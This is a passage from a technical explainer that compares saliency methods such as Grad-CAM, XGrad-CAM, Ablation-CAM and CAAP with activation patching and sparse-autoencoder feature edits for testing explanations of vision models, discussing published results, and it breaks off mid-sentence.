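If the gradient is the same in every cell, as it is just before global average pooling, the covariance is zero and Grad-CAM's channel weight gives exactly the first-order prediction. If the activations are high where the gradient is low, Grad-CAM's estimate is too high. In the earlier example with position-specific weights, it predicts that zeroing the channel lowers the score by 6, but the score rises by 2.

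XGrad-CAM, one of the methods that marked the unusable part of the image in an earlier test, corrects this total. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, begin with the requirement that each channel's share of the map should equal the fall in score when that channel is set to zero. Using the first-order forecast for this fall, they get a weighted average of the gradients:

$$\alpha_k^{X} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\,\partial y/\partial A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}}.$$

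In the same example, this weight is −2/6, so the prediction for the whole channel is correct. But the same weight still applies to every cell, and because it is negative, the ReLU leaves the heatmap blank even though the bottom right supports the class.

### How accurate the forecast is

A network made only of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling is piecewise linear, so the first-order forecast of its score is exact until a change switches a ReLU on or off, or changes which value in a pooling block is the largest. Removing one weak activation may cause no such switch, but removing a whole region probably causes many.

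Fu and colleagues measured the forecast's error for single channels at the last spatial layer of five networks, using 1,000 images. The average error was small, which is reassuring for single channels, but the average includes every channel in the layer, and many of them may barely affect the score.

A more demanding test comes from work on pruning, which makes networks smaller and faster by deleting channels. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used the first-order forecast to choose which channels to delete. They trained VGG-16 to recognise 200 bird species, then removed its 4,224 channels one at a time and recorded how much each removal changed the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They ranked the channels by this change and compared the ranking with the one from the forecast.

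Within layers, the forecast's rank correlation averaged 0.73. It was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last convolutional layer, where people usually apply Grad-CAM. Ranking channels by their mean activation gave 0.56, and by the size of their filter weights, 0.27. Over five combinations of network and dataset, the forecast's correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.81. It was lowest for AlexNet on ImageNet, where ranking by the size of the filter weights gave almost the same correlation, 0.57.

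The forecast is therefore useful for deciding which channels to examine first. But the pruning test did not account for the sign of the change, and it averaged over many images. A heatmap for a single photo requires the correct sign for that photo, which is harder to predict.

Molchanov and colleagues also found that the effects of removing channels one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together, because removing one channel changes how much the others matter. Deleting the channels whose individual removal changed the loss least, in either direction, preserved accuracy better than deleting those whose removal reduced the loss. These rankings used measured effects, so inaccurate estimates can't explain the result.

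Researchers use the same approximation in language models, where it is called attribution patching. Activation patching is the exact version. It runs a model on two similar prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the second measurement with a forecast:

$$\Delta y \approx \sum \big(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}}\big)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

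$a_{\text{corrupted}}$ is the model's own activation in the second run, and $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the copied one. If the copied activation is zero, the forecast is gradient times activation with the sign reversed, because the forecast now gives the change in the output instead of how far the output falls.

Attribution patching is faster than activation patching because it covers all activations with two forward passes and one backward pass, while activation patching needs a forward pass for every activation tested. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for patching every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, on a 100-token prompt.

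In Nanda's tests, the forecast was decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, but poor for large ones, such as the residual stream (the full vector that a transformer carries from layer to layer at each position). Zeroing an image patch's whole vector in a vision transformer is also a large change of this kind. Nanda recommends using the forecast to find promising activations and then checking those with real patching, which would also be sensible for heatmaps.

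### A case where the forecast fails

Suppose that a score depends on two activations, $a$ and $b$:

$$s = 1-\text{ReLU}(1-a-b),\qquad a=b=1.$$

The value inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the score is 1. Small changes to $a$ or $b$ leave the ReLU's output at 0, so both gradients are zero. The forecast from the gradients is therefore that removing $a$, $b$ or both won't change the score.

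Setting only $a$ or only $b$ to zero brings the value inside the ReLU to 0, and the score stays at 1. Setting both to zero brings that value to 1, and the score falls to 0. The earlier kitchen classifier, which needs only a kettle or a stove, behaves this way.

Grad-CAM's heatmap would be blank, as with the capped score earlier. The example is also a problem for measuring the effect of removing one activation at a time. Each measurement is correct, but together they suggest that neither activation matters. Only removing both shows that the score depends on them.

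Inserting activations gives a different result. If both start at zero, setting either $a$ or $b$ alone to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1. Insertion therefore shows that both matter, but their effects add up to 2, twice the score. Integrated gradients, taken from zero to the real values, assign 0.5 to each, which adds up to the score of 1.

Inserting one activation has no effect when the model needs two. If the score is $s=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and both activations start at 0, setting either one to 1 leaves the score at 0. If both start at 1, the score is 1, and setting either one to 0 lowers it to 0. Insertion tests whether an activation is sufficient for the output, and removal tests whether it is necessary. Nanda considers sufficiency the stronger evidence but finds both tests useful.

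### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, avoid gradients by measuring the effect of removing each channel. They set one feature map to zero, run the rest of the network again and record the new class score $y_{-k}$. As *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the formula, the channel's weight is

$$\alpha_k^{\text{abl}} = \frac{y-y_{-k}}{y}.$$

The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM. VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so one heatmap needs 512 extra runs through the later layers.

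This solves the saturation problem only if $a$ and $b$ are cells of the same channel. Zeroing that channel removes both, so the score falls by 1, the weight is positive, and both cells appear in the heatmap. If they are in different channels, removing either channel alone does not change the score, and the heatmap is blank, as with Grad-CAM.

To compare the methods, Desai and Ramaswamy kept a fixed share of the pixels in each ImageNet photo, those with the highest heatmap values, and measured how much the network's confidence fell.

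| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.85% | 43.36% | 60.01% |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 34.45% | 40.28% | 53.29% |
| AlexNet | 20% | 76.38% | 80.65% | 78.16% |
| AlexNet | 50% | 76.62% | 80.42% | 79.36% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.01% | 31.70% | not tested |

*Average loss of confidence, from Desai and Ramaswamy. Lower is better.*

Ablation-CAM moderately outperforms Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and AlexNet, which have several fully connected layers after the feature maps. The two methods nearly tie on ResNet-50, as expected, because it ends in global average pooling. With that design, the first-order estimate of the effect of switching off a feature map is already exact, so measuring the effect directly adds no information.

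Fu and colleagues proved that the two heatmaps are identical in such networks if each channel's fall in score is divided by the sum of its activations. Desai and Ramaswamy instead divided by the class score, which is the same for every channel. High activations therefore increase a channel's weight and then count again in the heatmap. This may explain why the scores for ResNet-50 are close but not equal.

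The results also weaken the case for Grad-CAM++. It did better than Grad-CAM in its original tests on VGG-16, but Desai and Ramaswamy point out that its heatmaps could cover a larger area in those tests. With the same number of pixels for each method, Grad-CAM++ did clearly worse than Grad-CAM on VGG-16, though slightly better on AlexNet.

AlexNet lost about as much confidence with half the photo visible as with a fifth, which suggests that missing evidence was not the main cause. Desai and Ramaswamy suggest that AlexNet generalises less well than VGG-16. Masked photos may be so unfamiliar to AlexNet that the masking itself causes most of the loss in confidence.

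### What to put in the gap

As in deletion tests, a filler can change the score simply because it is unfamiliar to the network. A grey or black patch has straight, sharp edges, which many filters respond to. The patch may also resemble a real object, such as a screen or a road sign. Blurring leaves softer edges but keeps colours and large shapes, so a bird's blue feathers may still appear as a blue smudge.

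Zeros inside the network can be just as unusual. After a ReLU, a zero in one channel is normal and means the filter didn't detect its pattern, but zeros in every channel at the same location may never occur in a real photo. In a transformer, activations can be positive or negative, so a zero doesn't mean a property is absent. If an activation is about 2.8 in most photos and 3 in this one, zeroing it mostly removes the part that most photos share.

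One alternative is the channel's average over many images. If $r^k_{ij}$ is the replacement value, the forecast becomes

$$y(A)-y(A') \approx \sum_{(k,i,j)\in R}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\big(A^k_{ij}-r^k_{ij}\big).$$

If an activation is 3 and the gradient of the class score with respect to it is 2, replacing the activation with 0 gives a predicted drop in the score of 6. Replacing it with a typical value of 2.8 gives a predicted drop of 0.4. Both calculations are correct, but only the second measures how this photo differs from a typical one.

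Replacing activations with their averages can also produce unrealistic values. If a channel is 0 in half of all photos and 10 in the other half, its average of 5 never occurs. Averaging each channel separately also ignores which channels tend to be active together, so the resulting vector may not match any real patch.

Activations from another image avoid this because the network produced them. They can still be inconsistent with the activations around them, and they carry content from the other image. If someone replaces the activations for a dog's head with activations from a photo of a cat, the "dog" score may fall because the head is gone or because there is now evidence for a cat. Averaging over several replacement images makes the result depend less on any one of them.

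The best replacement for the highlighted activations comes from a second image that differs only in the property of interest. In language models, Nanda uses two prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as which of two people gives the other a bag, so anything the prompts share cancels out. For the nurse classifier, the pair would be two photos of the same person, with and without a stethoscope. Such pairs are much harder to make with photos than with sentences.

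### Activation patching in vision transformers

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) builds heatmaps for vision transformers by inserting activations. The method, CAAP, runs the model once on the real photo and once on a blank image. For each patch, it copies the activations of that patch and its immediate neighbours from the real run into the blank run. The model then finishes the blank run, and its score for the class becomes the patch's value in the heatmap.

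CAAP copies activations from the first layer up to about two thirds of the model's depth. Patches within an object exchange information mainly in the early and middle layers. In later layers, they take in more of the background, so a patch's vector contains less information about its own location. When Izadi and colleagues varied the last copied layer, heatmaps were most faithful with a cutoff in the middle of the network. Copying one patch without its neighbours worked worst, which suggests that the evidence for a class is spread over several patches. Zeroing a single cell probably leaves much of it in place.

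The researchers compared CAAP with nine other methods on ImageNet photos. The table shows results for the large versions of four models. The first score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The second is the hit rate in the pointing game.

| Model | Insertion − deletion, Grad-CAM | Insertion − deletion, CAAP | Pointing, Grad-CAM | Pointing, CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
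| ViT | 21.4 | 30.8 | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| CLIP | 26.5 | 41.5 | 56.3% | 74.2% |
| DINOv2 | 26.7 | 37.0 | 43.8% | 41.4% |
| DeiT3 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 70.3% | 82.8% |

*Results from Izadi and colleagues.*

CAAP is ahead everywhere except in the pointing game on DINOv2, where the difference is well within the margin of error. The paper probably contains an error for the small version of DeiT3, where it lists the difference between CAAP's insertion and deletion scores as 34.8, behind Grad-CAM's 39.8. The scores it lists for CAAP are 68.2 and 26.7, which differ by 41.5 and would put CAAP ahead.

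Measuring an effect doesn't always give a higher score than estimating it. On the large DeiT3, a gradient-based method called Libra IxG+ scored 35.8, higher than CAAP. The comparison with Grad-CAM also depends on which of its many adaptations to transformers the researchers used, which they don't specify in their account of the experiments.

Another comparison directly tests the problem of redundant evidence. Izadi and colleagues made heatmaps by hiding one small area of pixels at a time and recording the fall in score. They then ran the usual deletion test, which removes pixels cumulatively. On the large ViT, these heatmaps scored 58.9 (lower is better), compared with 55.6 for heatmaps made by pasting one area into a blank image and 42.7 for CAAP. Hiding one area at a time was also the worst of the three methods on the other three transformers. So heatmaps made by removing areas one at a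 time were poor predictors of what happens when many areas are removed together. One would expect this if several patches carry the same evidence, as in the example with $a$ and $b$.

On convolutional networks, the gap almost disappeared. For ResNet-50, hiding pixels gave a deletion score of 14.7 and an insertion score of 62.2, compared with 15.6 and 64.9 for CAAP. Izadi and colleagues suggest that these networks rely more on local features, so hiding an area removes most of the evidence it provides. Whether hiding pixels is a good substitute for changing activations therefore depends on the type of network.

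The researchers also tried five kinds of blank image: black, white, the average colour, random noise and blurred noise. The insertion and deletion scores hardly changed, whereas in the breast MRI study the replacement strongly affected the score for random removal. The difference may be because CAAP uses the same blank background for every patch. Any disturbance from that background probably affects all patches about equally and leaves their order unchanged, while the effect of a filler in a partly hidden photo is not evened out in this way.

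### Removing channels from the whole model

Zeroing cells changes the result for one photo but not the model. Removing something from the model requires a change that applies to every photo. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied such a change to a VGG-16 that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene.

The researchers removed the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal lowered accuracy for one class on the training photos. For "ski resort", the four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed groups of channels, without retraining the network, and tested it on new photos.

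| Channels in the last layer | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0% | not reported |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

*Accuracy, from Bau and colleagues. Guessing would score 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last.*

The results were similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

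A small set of channels can therefore be both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising a class. But Bau and colleagues chose the channels by measuring their effect over many photos. Grad-CAM may give its largest weights to different channels, because it computes them from the gradients for a single photo.

The experiment also removed the ability to recognise a kind of scene, not a property such as snow. Accuracy on other snowy scenes may have fallen too, and an average over 365 classes could hide that. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one channel from a scene classifier lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but the loss was uneven across classes.

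Labels such as "snow" are also approximate. Bau and colleagues named each channel after the concept that best matched the places where it was most active. The "airplane" channel overlapped with airplanes at an IoU of only 0.09, although its highest activation separated photos of airplanes from other photos with 85.6% accuracy.

A property can also be spread over many channels. Bau and colleagues tested this in networks that generate images, where the effect of removing a channel is visible in the picture. Zeroing 20 tree channels in a network that generates images of churches removed more than half of the tree pixels, but not all. In a network that generates images of kitchens, some pictures had windows even though the window channel was inactive.

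A network can partly recover from losing feature maps if training continues. When Molchanov and colleagues deleted about a third of the feature maps in an ImageNet version of VGG-16, its top-five accuracy fell from 89.3% to 83%. Five more rounds of training raised it to 87%. The remaining feature maps had compensated for some of the loss, so deleting a feature map doesn't guarantee that what it represented stays out of the model.

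### Hiding the highlighted region during training

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) deliberately uses this ability to adapt, hiding the clue a classifier first relied on so that it has to use others. It first trains the classifier as usual and makes an XGrad-CAM heatmap of the classifier's prediction for every training photo. It then sets the most strongly highlighted pixels to zero and trains the classifier for one more round on the masked photos with the original labels.

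The threshold for each photo is the heatmap's mean plus two standard deviations. Lower thresholds hid too much of the photo, and three standard deviations hid almost nothing. More than one round of training, or larger training steps, made the classifier forget useful features.

In a simple test, the classifier had to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. During training, 99% of the low digits had a small blue square in the top left corner, compared with 1% of the high digits. The ordinary classifier relied on the square. MaskTune did much better than the ordinary classifier, both on digits without squares and on a test set with the squares on the high digits. It also clearly beat a version that masked random areas, so the position of the mask mattered.

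Two photo tests measured accuracy in the worst-performing group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the classifier had to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 0.85% of the training photos showed blond men, so it could use gender as a shortcut. In Waterbirds, it had to tell water birds from land birds in photos where the background usually indicated the answer.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, MaskTune | Average, ordinary training | Average, MaskTune |
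|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.2% | 78.0% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds | 80.8% | 86.4% | 94.0% | 93.0% |

*Accuracy from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, who took the CelebA result for ordinary training from earlier work.*

A further test used nine broad ImageNet classes. When the researchers removed the background from the test photos, accuracy was 88.1% with MaskTune and 85.6% with ordinary training. On the original photos, MaskTune was slightly less accurate than ordinary training, at 95.6% compared with 96.3%.

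These results show that a heatmap can be accurate enough to change what a model relies on, without anyone labelling the shortcut. But MaskTune hides whatever the model first relied on, whether that is a shortcut or a proper feature. If the classifier already recognises a bird by its beak, MaskTune hides the beak. The final classifier uses a wider range of evidence, which may still include the shortcut. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also expect the method to fail if the shortcut is a faint change to every pixel, such as a slight tint from a particular camera, because masking one region would not remove it.

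Keeping the original label can also be a problem when the mask covers most of the object. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) also uses CAM heatmaps to choose the masks, but it fills the gaps with content from other images. It then trains the model to match the features that the original pre-trained model computes for the same altered image, rather than to predict the original label.

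### When hiding a place removes a feature

Hiding a highlighted area can substitute for removing a feature if no other feature shares that area, as with the blue square in the digit test and the source tag in the horse photos. The tag covers no part of the horse, so if hiding it lowers the "horse" score, the drop can only come from the missing tag or from the filler. Hiding an equally large area elsewhere with the same filler helps to separate these two causes.

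The mask must also cover every copy of the feature. If a photo has two source tags, hiding one may have no effect, as in the example with $a$ and $b$. When the score doesn't fall, the user should hide several highlighted areas together before concluding that the model ignores them. In a vision transformer, it is safer to hide the patches at the input than to zero them in a late layer, because by then self-attention has spread their information to other patches.

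If hiding a face lowers the "nurse" score, the classifier used something about the face, but the result doesn't show which property. Hiding a smaller area doesn't help when two properties share the same pixels, as the colour and texture of a feather do. Zeroing a channel can separate them only if the network represents them in different channels. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions in activation space that separate such properties more reliably.

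## Removing one feature instead of one place: the comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions from a large learned set. If one direction stands for blue feathers, a researcher can subtract it from the patches on a bird's wing and keep their texture and shape. Zeroing those patches would remove the texture and shape along with the blue feathers.

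*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes SAEs better than Grad-CAM for testing explanations. It says Grad-CAM produces a hypothesis about a prediction but "provides no natural way to experimentally validate the hypothesis". The paper was later retitled *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*. On the website *Behold, My Stuff*, Stevens compares using saliency maps, which include Grad-CAM, to watching objects fall without being able to drop one.

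### How the edit works

Each patch vector in a base-size vision transformer has 768 channels, but the model probably recognises far more than 768 properties, so a single channel often responds to several unrelated things. SAEs rest on the assumption that each property has its own direction, which is a particular mix of channels, and that each patch contains only a few properties.

Stevens and colleagues trained their SAEs on 100 million patch vectors from ImageNet photos, taken from layer 11 of a 12-layer transformer. For a patch vector $x$, the SAE computes

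$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $f$ has 24,576 entries, 32 times as many as $x$, but most of them are zero. Column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature direction $d_k$, scaled to length 1, and $f_k$ is the amount of that feature in the patch. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1,$$

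where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second keeps most of the list at zero. Training uses no labels, so people have to work out what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the images where it is most active.

The intervention has six steps:

1. Encode $x$ as $f$ and compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = x-\hat{x}$.
3. Change the chosen entries of $f$ to get $f'$.
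4. Decode $f'$ to get $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the error back, so that $x' = \hat{x}'+e$.
6. Run the rest of the model on $x$ and on $x'$, and compare the outputs.

Substituting the earlier steps into the fifth gives $x' = x+W_{\text{dec}}(f'-f)$. If only feature $k$ changes, this reduces to

$$x' = x+(f'_k-f_k)\,d_k.$$

The procedure therefore moves the vector only along the feature's direction. Suppose $x = (3, 5, 1)$, the feature direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the feature's value is 2. Setting that value to zero gives $(1.8, 3.4, 1)$. Zeroing the second channel would give $(3, 0, 1)$, and zeroing the whole patch would give $(0, 0, 0)$.

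The formula removes a direction exactly, but this may not remove the property the direction stands for. Adding back the error $e$ also restores any information about blue feathers that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The directions also overlap, because 24,576 directions cannot all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. If two of them have a dot product of 0.3, subtracting 2 units of one also takes 0.6 from the vector's component along the other.

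### Blue feathers and sand

In their first demonstration, Stevens and colleagues used CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. They added a linear classifier that takes the class token as input and distinguishes 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. In a photo of a blue jay, they selected patches on the wing, and the software listed the strongest SAE features in those patches, along with other photos that most activated each feature. One feature appeared to represent blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. The paper gives three more examples.

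| Original prediction | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

*Bird examples from Stevens and colleagues.*

The second demonstration used semantic segmentation. The model was DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions, with a linear head that assigns one of 151 classes to each patch in a 16 × 16 grid. It reached 35.1 mIoU on ADE20K, a collection of scene photos in which every pixel is labeled with a class. The best segmentation models score much higher, but Stevens and colleagues considered this good enough for testing the edits.

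In a photo of a beach, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch, then ran the last transformer layer and the head. The model now labeled the former sand patches "earth, ground" or "water", and its predictions for the other patches barely changed. In other photos, suppressing one feature removed a painting or a toilet from the prediction. Suppressing a "bed" feature changed the bedspread's label to "table" and the pillows' label to "pillow".

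Zeroing the sand patches would have been much less informative. The head computes the score for class $c$ as $w_c\cdot x+b_c$, so patches zeroed just before the head would all get the class with the largest constant $b_c$, whether they had shown sand, grass or a dog. Stevens and colleagues made their edit one layer earlier. Zeroing a patch there would erase everything the model had stored in it, though self-attention could still bring in information from neighbouring patches. Suppressing only the sand feature left enough information for the head to choose a plausible second-best class.

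The stability of the other patches is weaker evidence than it looks. An SAE feature is already zero in most patches. If the researchers suppressed the sand feature by setting it to zero, the patches where it was inactive kept exactly the same vectors, and their predictions could change only through self-attention in the one remaining layer.

### Can Grad-CAM's hypothesis be tested?

The claim about Grad-CAM is too strong if taken literally, because researchers can test a heatmap by switching off the highlighted pixels or activations, and the test can show that the heatmap is wrong.

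Zeroing the wing removes its colour and texture together, while an SAE lets us test colour separately if it has found a direction for colour.

The two methods can also work together. In the blue jay example, a person chose the patches on the wing, and a Grad-CAM heatmap could have chosen them instead. The gradients can help to choose the features too. Applying the first-order forecast to the SAE's edit gives

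$$y(x)-y(x') \approx (f_k-f'_k)\; d_k\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

for one patch, and adding this up over the patches gives a forecast for the whole image. One backward pass therefore provides a forecast for every feature in the SAE.

The published demonstrations are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works. They also lack a control with random directions. Similar species probably have similar activations, so pushing a blue jay's vector in many directions might change the predicted species to another bird of the same general shape. In all four bird examples, the new species lacked the marking that the researchers had suppressed, which makes coincidence less likely, although a person chose both the features and the examples.

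In one segmentation example, suppressing a "car" feature removed all the cars from a street scene, but also a van. The feature may represent vehicles in general, in which case the edit was precise and only the label was wrong. Or the edit may have disturbed a separate representation of vans. The result is hard to interpret because the segmentation would look the same in both cases.

### When the label is wrong

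An SAE feature gets its name from the places where it is most active, but what activated it may be elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature in CLIP that they named "Despair". In one photo, it was most active on a patch of floor in the background. They traced the activation back through the SAE and the transformer to the input and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the photo. The feature was active only when there was also a frowning face.

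Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) treats a feature's activation as the output to explain and computes how much each input patch contributed to it. In insertion tests, patches chosen by CaFE recovered the feature's activation better than the patches where the feature was most active. CaFE did slightly better even for features whose activations were in the expected places.

The researchers also checked the first 100 features in each layer by eye. At layer 22, near the end of this larger version of CLIP, about 14% were active in places that did not match their cause. Before layer 9, such features were rare and active only on the class token. The researchers acknowledge that these figures depend on their judgement, but one would expect repeated self-attention to produce the increase in later layers. The SAEs in the bird and sand examples also came from a late layer.

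A more direct way to check a label is to change the property in the image and see whether the feature responds. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) uses an image editor to make 2,933 pairs of bird photos that differ in one attribute, such as whether the belly is solid or striped. It also makes 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes that differ in whether one kind of object is present. It matches each attribute to a small group of SAE features using human annotations of the original photos, then tests those features on the edited pairs.

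If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features for the added attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute, their score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

When a solid belly becomes striped, the "striped" features should switch on (a change of 1) and the "solid" features should switch off (a change of −1). A perfect score is therefore 2 for the bird pairs and 1 for the scenes, which only lose objects.

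The SAEs recovered only part of what the models represented. Their features matched the human annotations much less well than a linear classifier trained with labels on the same activations. Larger SAEs were not always better. For one type of SAE trained on CLIP's bird activations, the match with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs had found features that correlated with an attribute in the original photos but did not respond properly when the attribute changed.

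Klotz and colleagues found that, in the everyday scenes, the feature that best matched "sports ball" was most active in four photos related to tennis, one of which had no visible ball. Suppressing this feature might well change a prediction, but that would not show that the model had relied on the ball. In another case, features matched to orange upperparts responded to birds with orange underparts, so they had captured the colour but not its location.

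The researchers also measured how often an edit switched the features for attributes it was not meant to change. The average was 0.21 for birds and 0.12 for scenes. Each group of features counts as either on or off, so about a fifth of the untouched bird attributes appeared to change. This drift is high enough to matter when the purpose is to isolate one property, although Klotz and colleagues call it low. Some of it may come from imperfect edits. In a blind check, people rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted.

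These SAEs had at most 4,096 features and worked on class tokens rather than patches, so the scores don't carry over directly to the SAEs in the blue jay and sand examples. It would still be useful to test the "blue feathers" feature in the same way, by editing the bird's colour to check the label and suppressing the feature to measure its effect on the prediction.

### No single quality score

Standard measures of SAE quality don't replace checking individual features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) built a score for how well a written description predicts a feature's activations. One language model receives captions of image patches from five photos, along with the feature's activation in each patch, and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses this description to predict the activations in ten other photos,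 five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues validated this score in a user study and compared it with common measures, including reconstruction accuracy, the number of active features and the overlap between directions. These measures didn't correlate with the score or with one another. An SAE with accurate reconstructions and few active features may therefore still have features that people can't interpret.

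The results also depend heavily on the vision model. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on activations from five vision transformers of the same size and evaluated them with seven measures. The choice of transformer explained over 90% of the variation in three measures and over 60% in five. For a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the SAE features had no more spatial structure than expected by chance. A successful "sand" edit in DINOv2 is therefore limited evidence that the method would work on another model.

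Gohil and colleagues also found that reconstruction error was a poor guide to how well an SAE preserved performance on later tasks. Across the transformers, the two measures diverged substantially, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Adding the reconstruction error back, as Stevens and colleagues do, avoids an immediate loss of performance, but editing the features cannot change anything in that error.

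A model may also use more than one direction to represent a property. In a blog post on the method Block-Sparse Featurizers, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that most concepts they found in vision models have several dimensions. Trees, for example, vary in size, species and leaf colour. If the model has separate dimensions for wet and dry sand, suppressing one direction would remove only part of its representation of sand.

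### Using Grad-CAM on a feature

Grad-CAM can help to check an SAE feature. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, replaces the class score in Grad-CAM's formula with the activation $\phi_l$ of an SAE feature:

$$\beta_k^l = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial \phi_l}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^l_{ij} = \Big|\sum_k \beta_k^l A^k_{ij}\Big|.$$

The resulting heatmap, called Grad-FAM, shows which areas influence the feature. It uses the absolute value instead of a ReLU because the features in Flovik's autoencoder can be negative. It therefore doesn't distinguish areas that raise the feature's value from areas that lower it. Grad-FAM also averages the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, so it can mark the wrong places for the same reason.

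Flovik tested this on a ResNet-18 that sorts photos into ten classes. The network predicted "church" for a photo that contained both a church and a golf ball. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the church tower. Grad-FAM showed one feature for the church as a whole, another for the golf ball and a third for the tower. Suppressing the church feature changed the prediction to "golf ball". Over the whole test set, the same edit reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. Ten separately trained SAEs gave nearly identical results.

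But this edit does not subtract a feature direction. It permanently weakens the weights $w_{ij}$ that connect channel $j$ to class $i$:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\max(0,\;1-\alpha|c_j|),$$

where $c_j$ is the feature direction's value in channel $j$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. If the direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $\alpha$ is 1, the weights from the two channels fall to 20% and 40% of their original size. This also weakens a feature with the direction $(0.6, -0.8)$, which is at right angles to the first. Subtracting the first direction would have left it alone. The edit is therefore closer to partly switching off several channels than to removing one feature.

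The edit can also have side effects. A "tower" feature was active for both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches largely unchanged and slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the features overlapped more between classes, and strong edits did more damage to other classes.

A comparison in the same paper shows that removing a class is not by itself evidence of an interpretable feature. Flovik adapted ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, to change the classifier's weights using a single example photo. The adapted method uses no SAE, but it also reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero with little effect on the other classes. Any method with access to the final weights can lower one class score. The blue jay example is a harder test because the new prediction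 should fit the removed property.

### A fair comparison

The documentation for the sand project's segmentation code, OSU NLP Group's *Module contrib.semseg*, describes a more systematic experiment. For each ADE20K class $c$, it changes one direction in the validation photos and measures

$$T = \frac{\text{patches of class } c \text{ that changed class}}{\text{all patches originally predicted as } c}$$

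and

$$O = \frac{\text{other patches that changed class}}{\text{all other patches}}.$$

A good feature should have a high target change rate $T$ and a low other change rate $O$. The experiment compares a random direction, a random SAE feature, a feature chosen automatically for the class, and a feature chosen by a person. The documentation gives no results, and the experiment does not include Grad-CAM.

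The size of the edit would also make the results hard to interpret. The code sets the feature to −2 times its highest observed value instead of zero. If the highest value is 20, a sand patch with a value of 10 is changed to −40, a shift of 50. A patch with no sand starts at 0 and still shifts by 40. The SAE's ReLU never produces negative values, so the edit pushes the vector away from sand instead of only removing the sand. A high target change rate would show that the direction can steer the model, but not that the model had relied on it.

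A fair comparison with Grad-CAM would use the same photos and the same layer for every edit. It would also match the size of the changes. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the vector of patch $i$, the total size is

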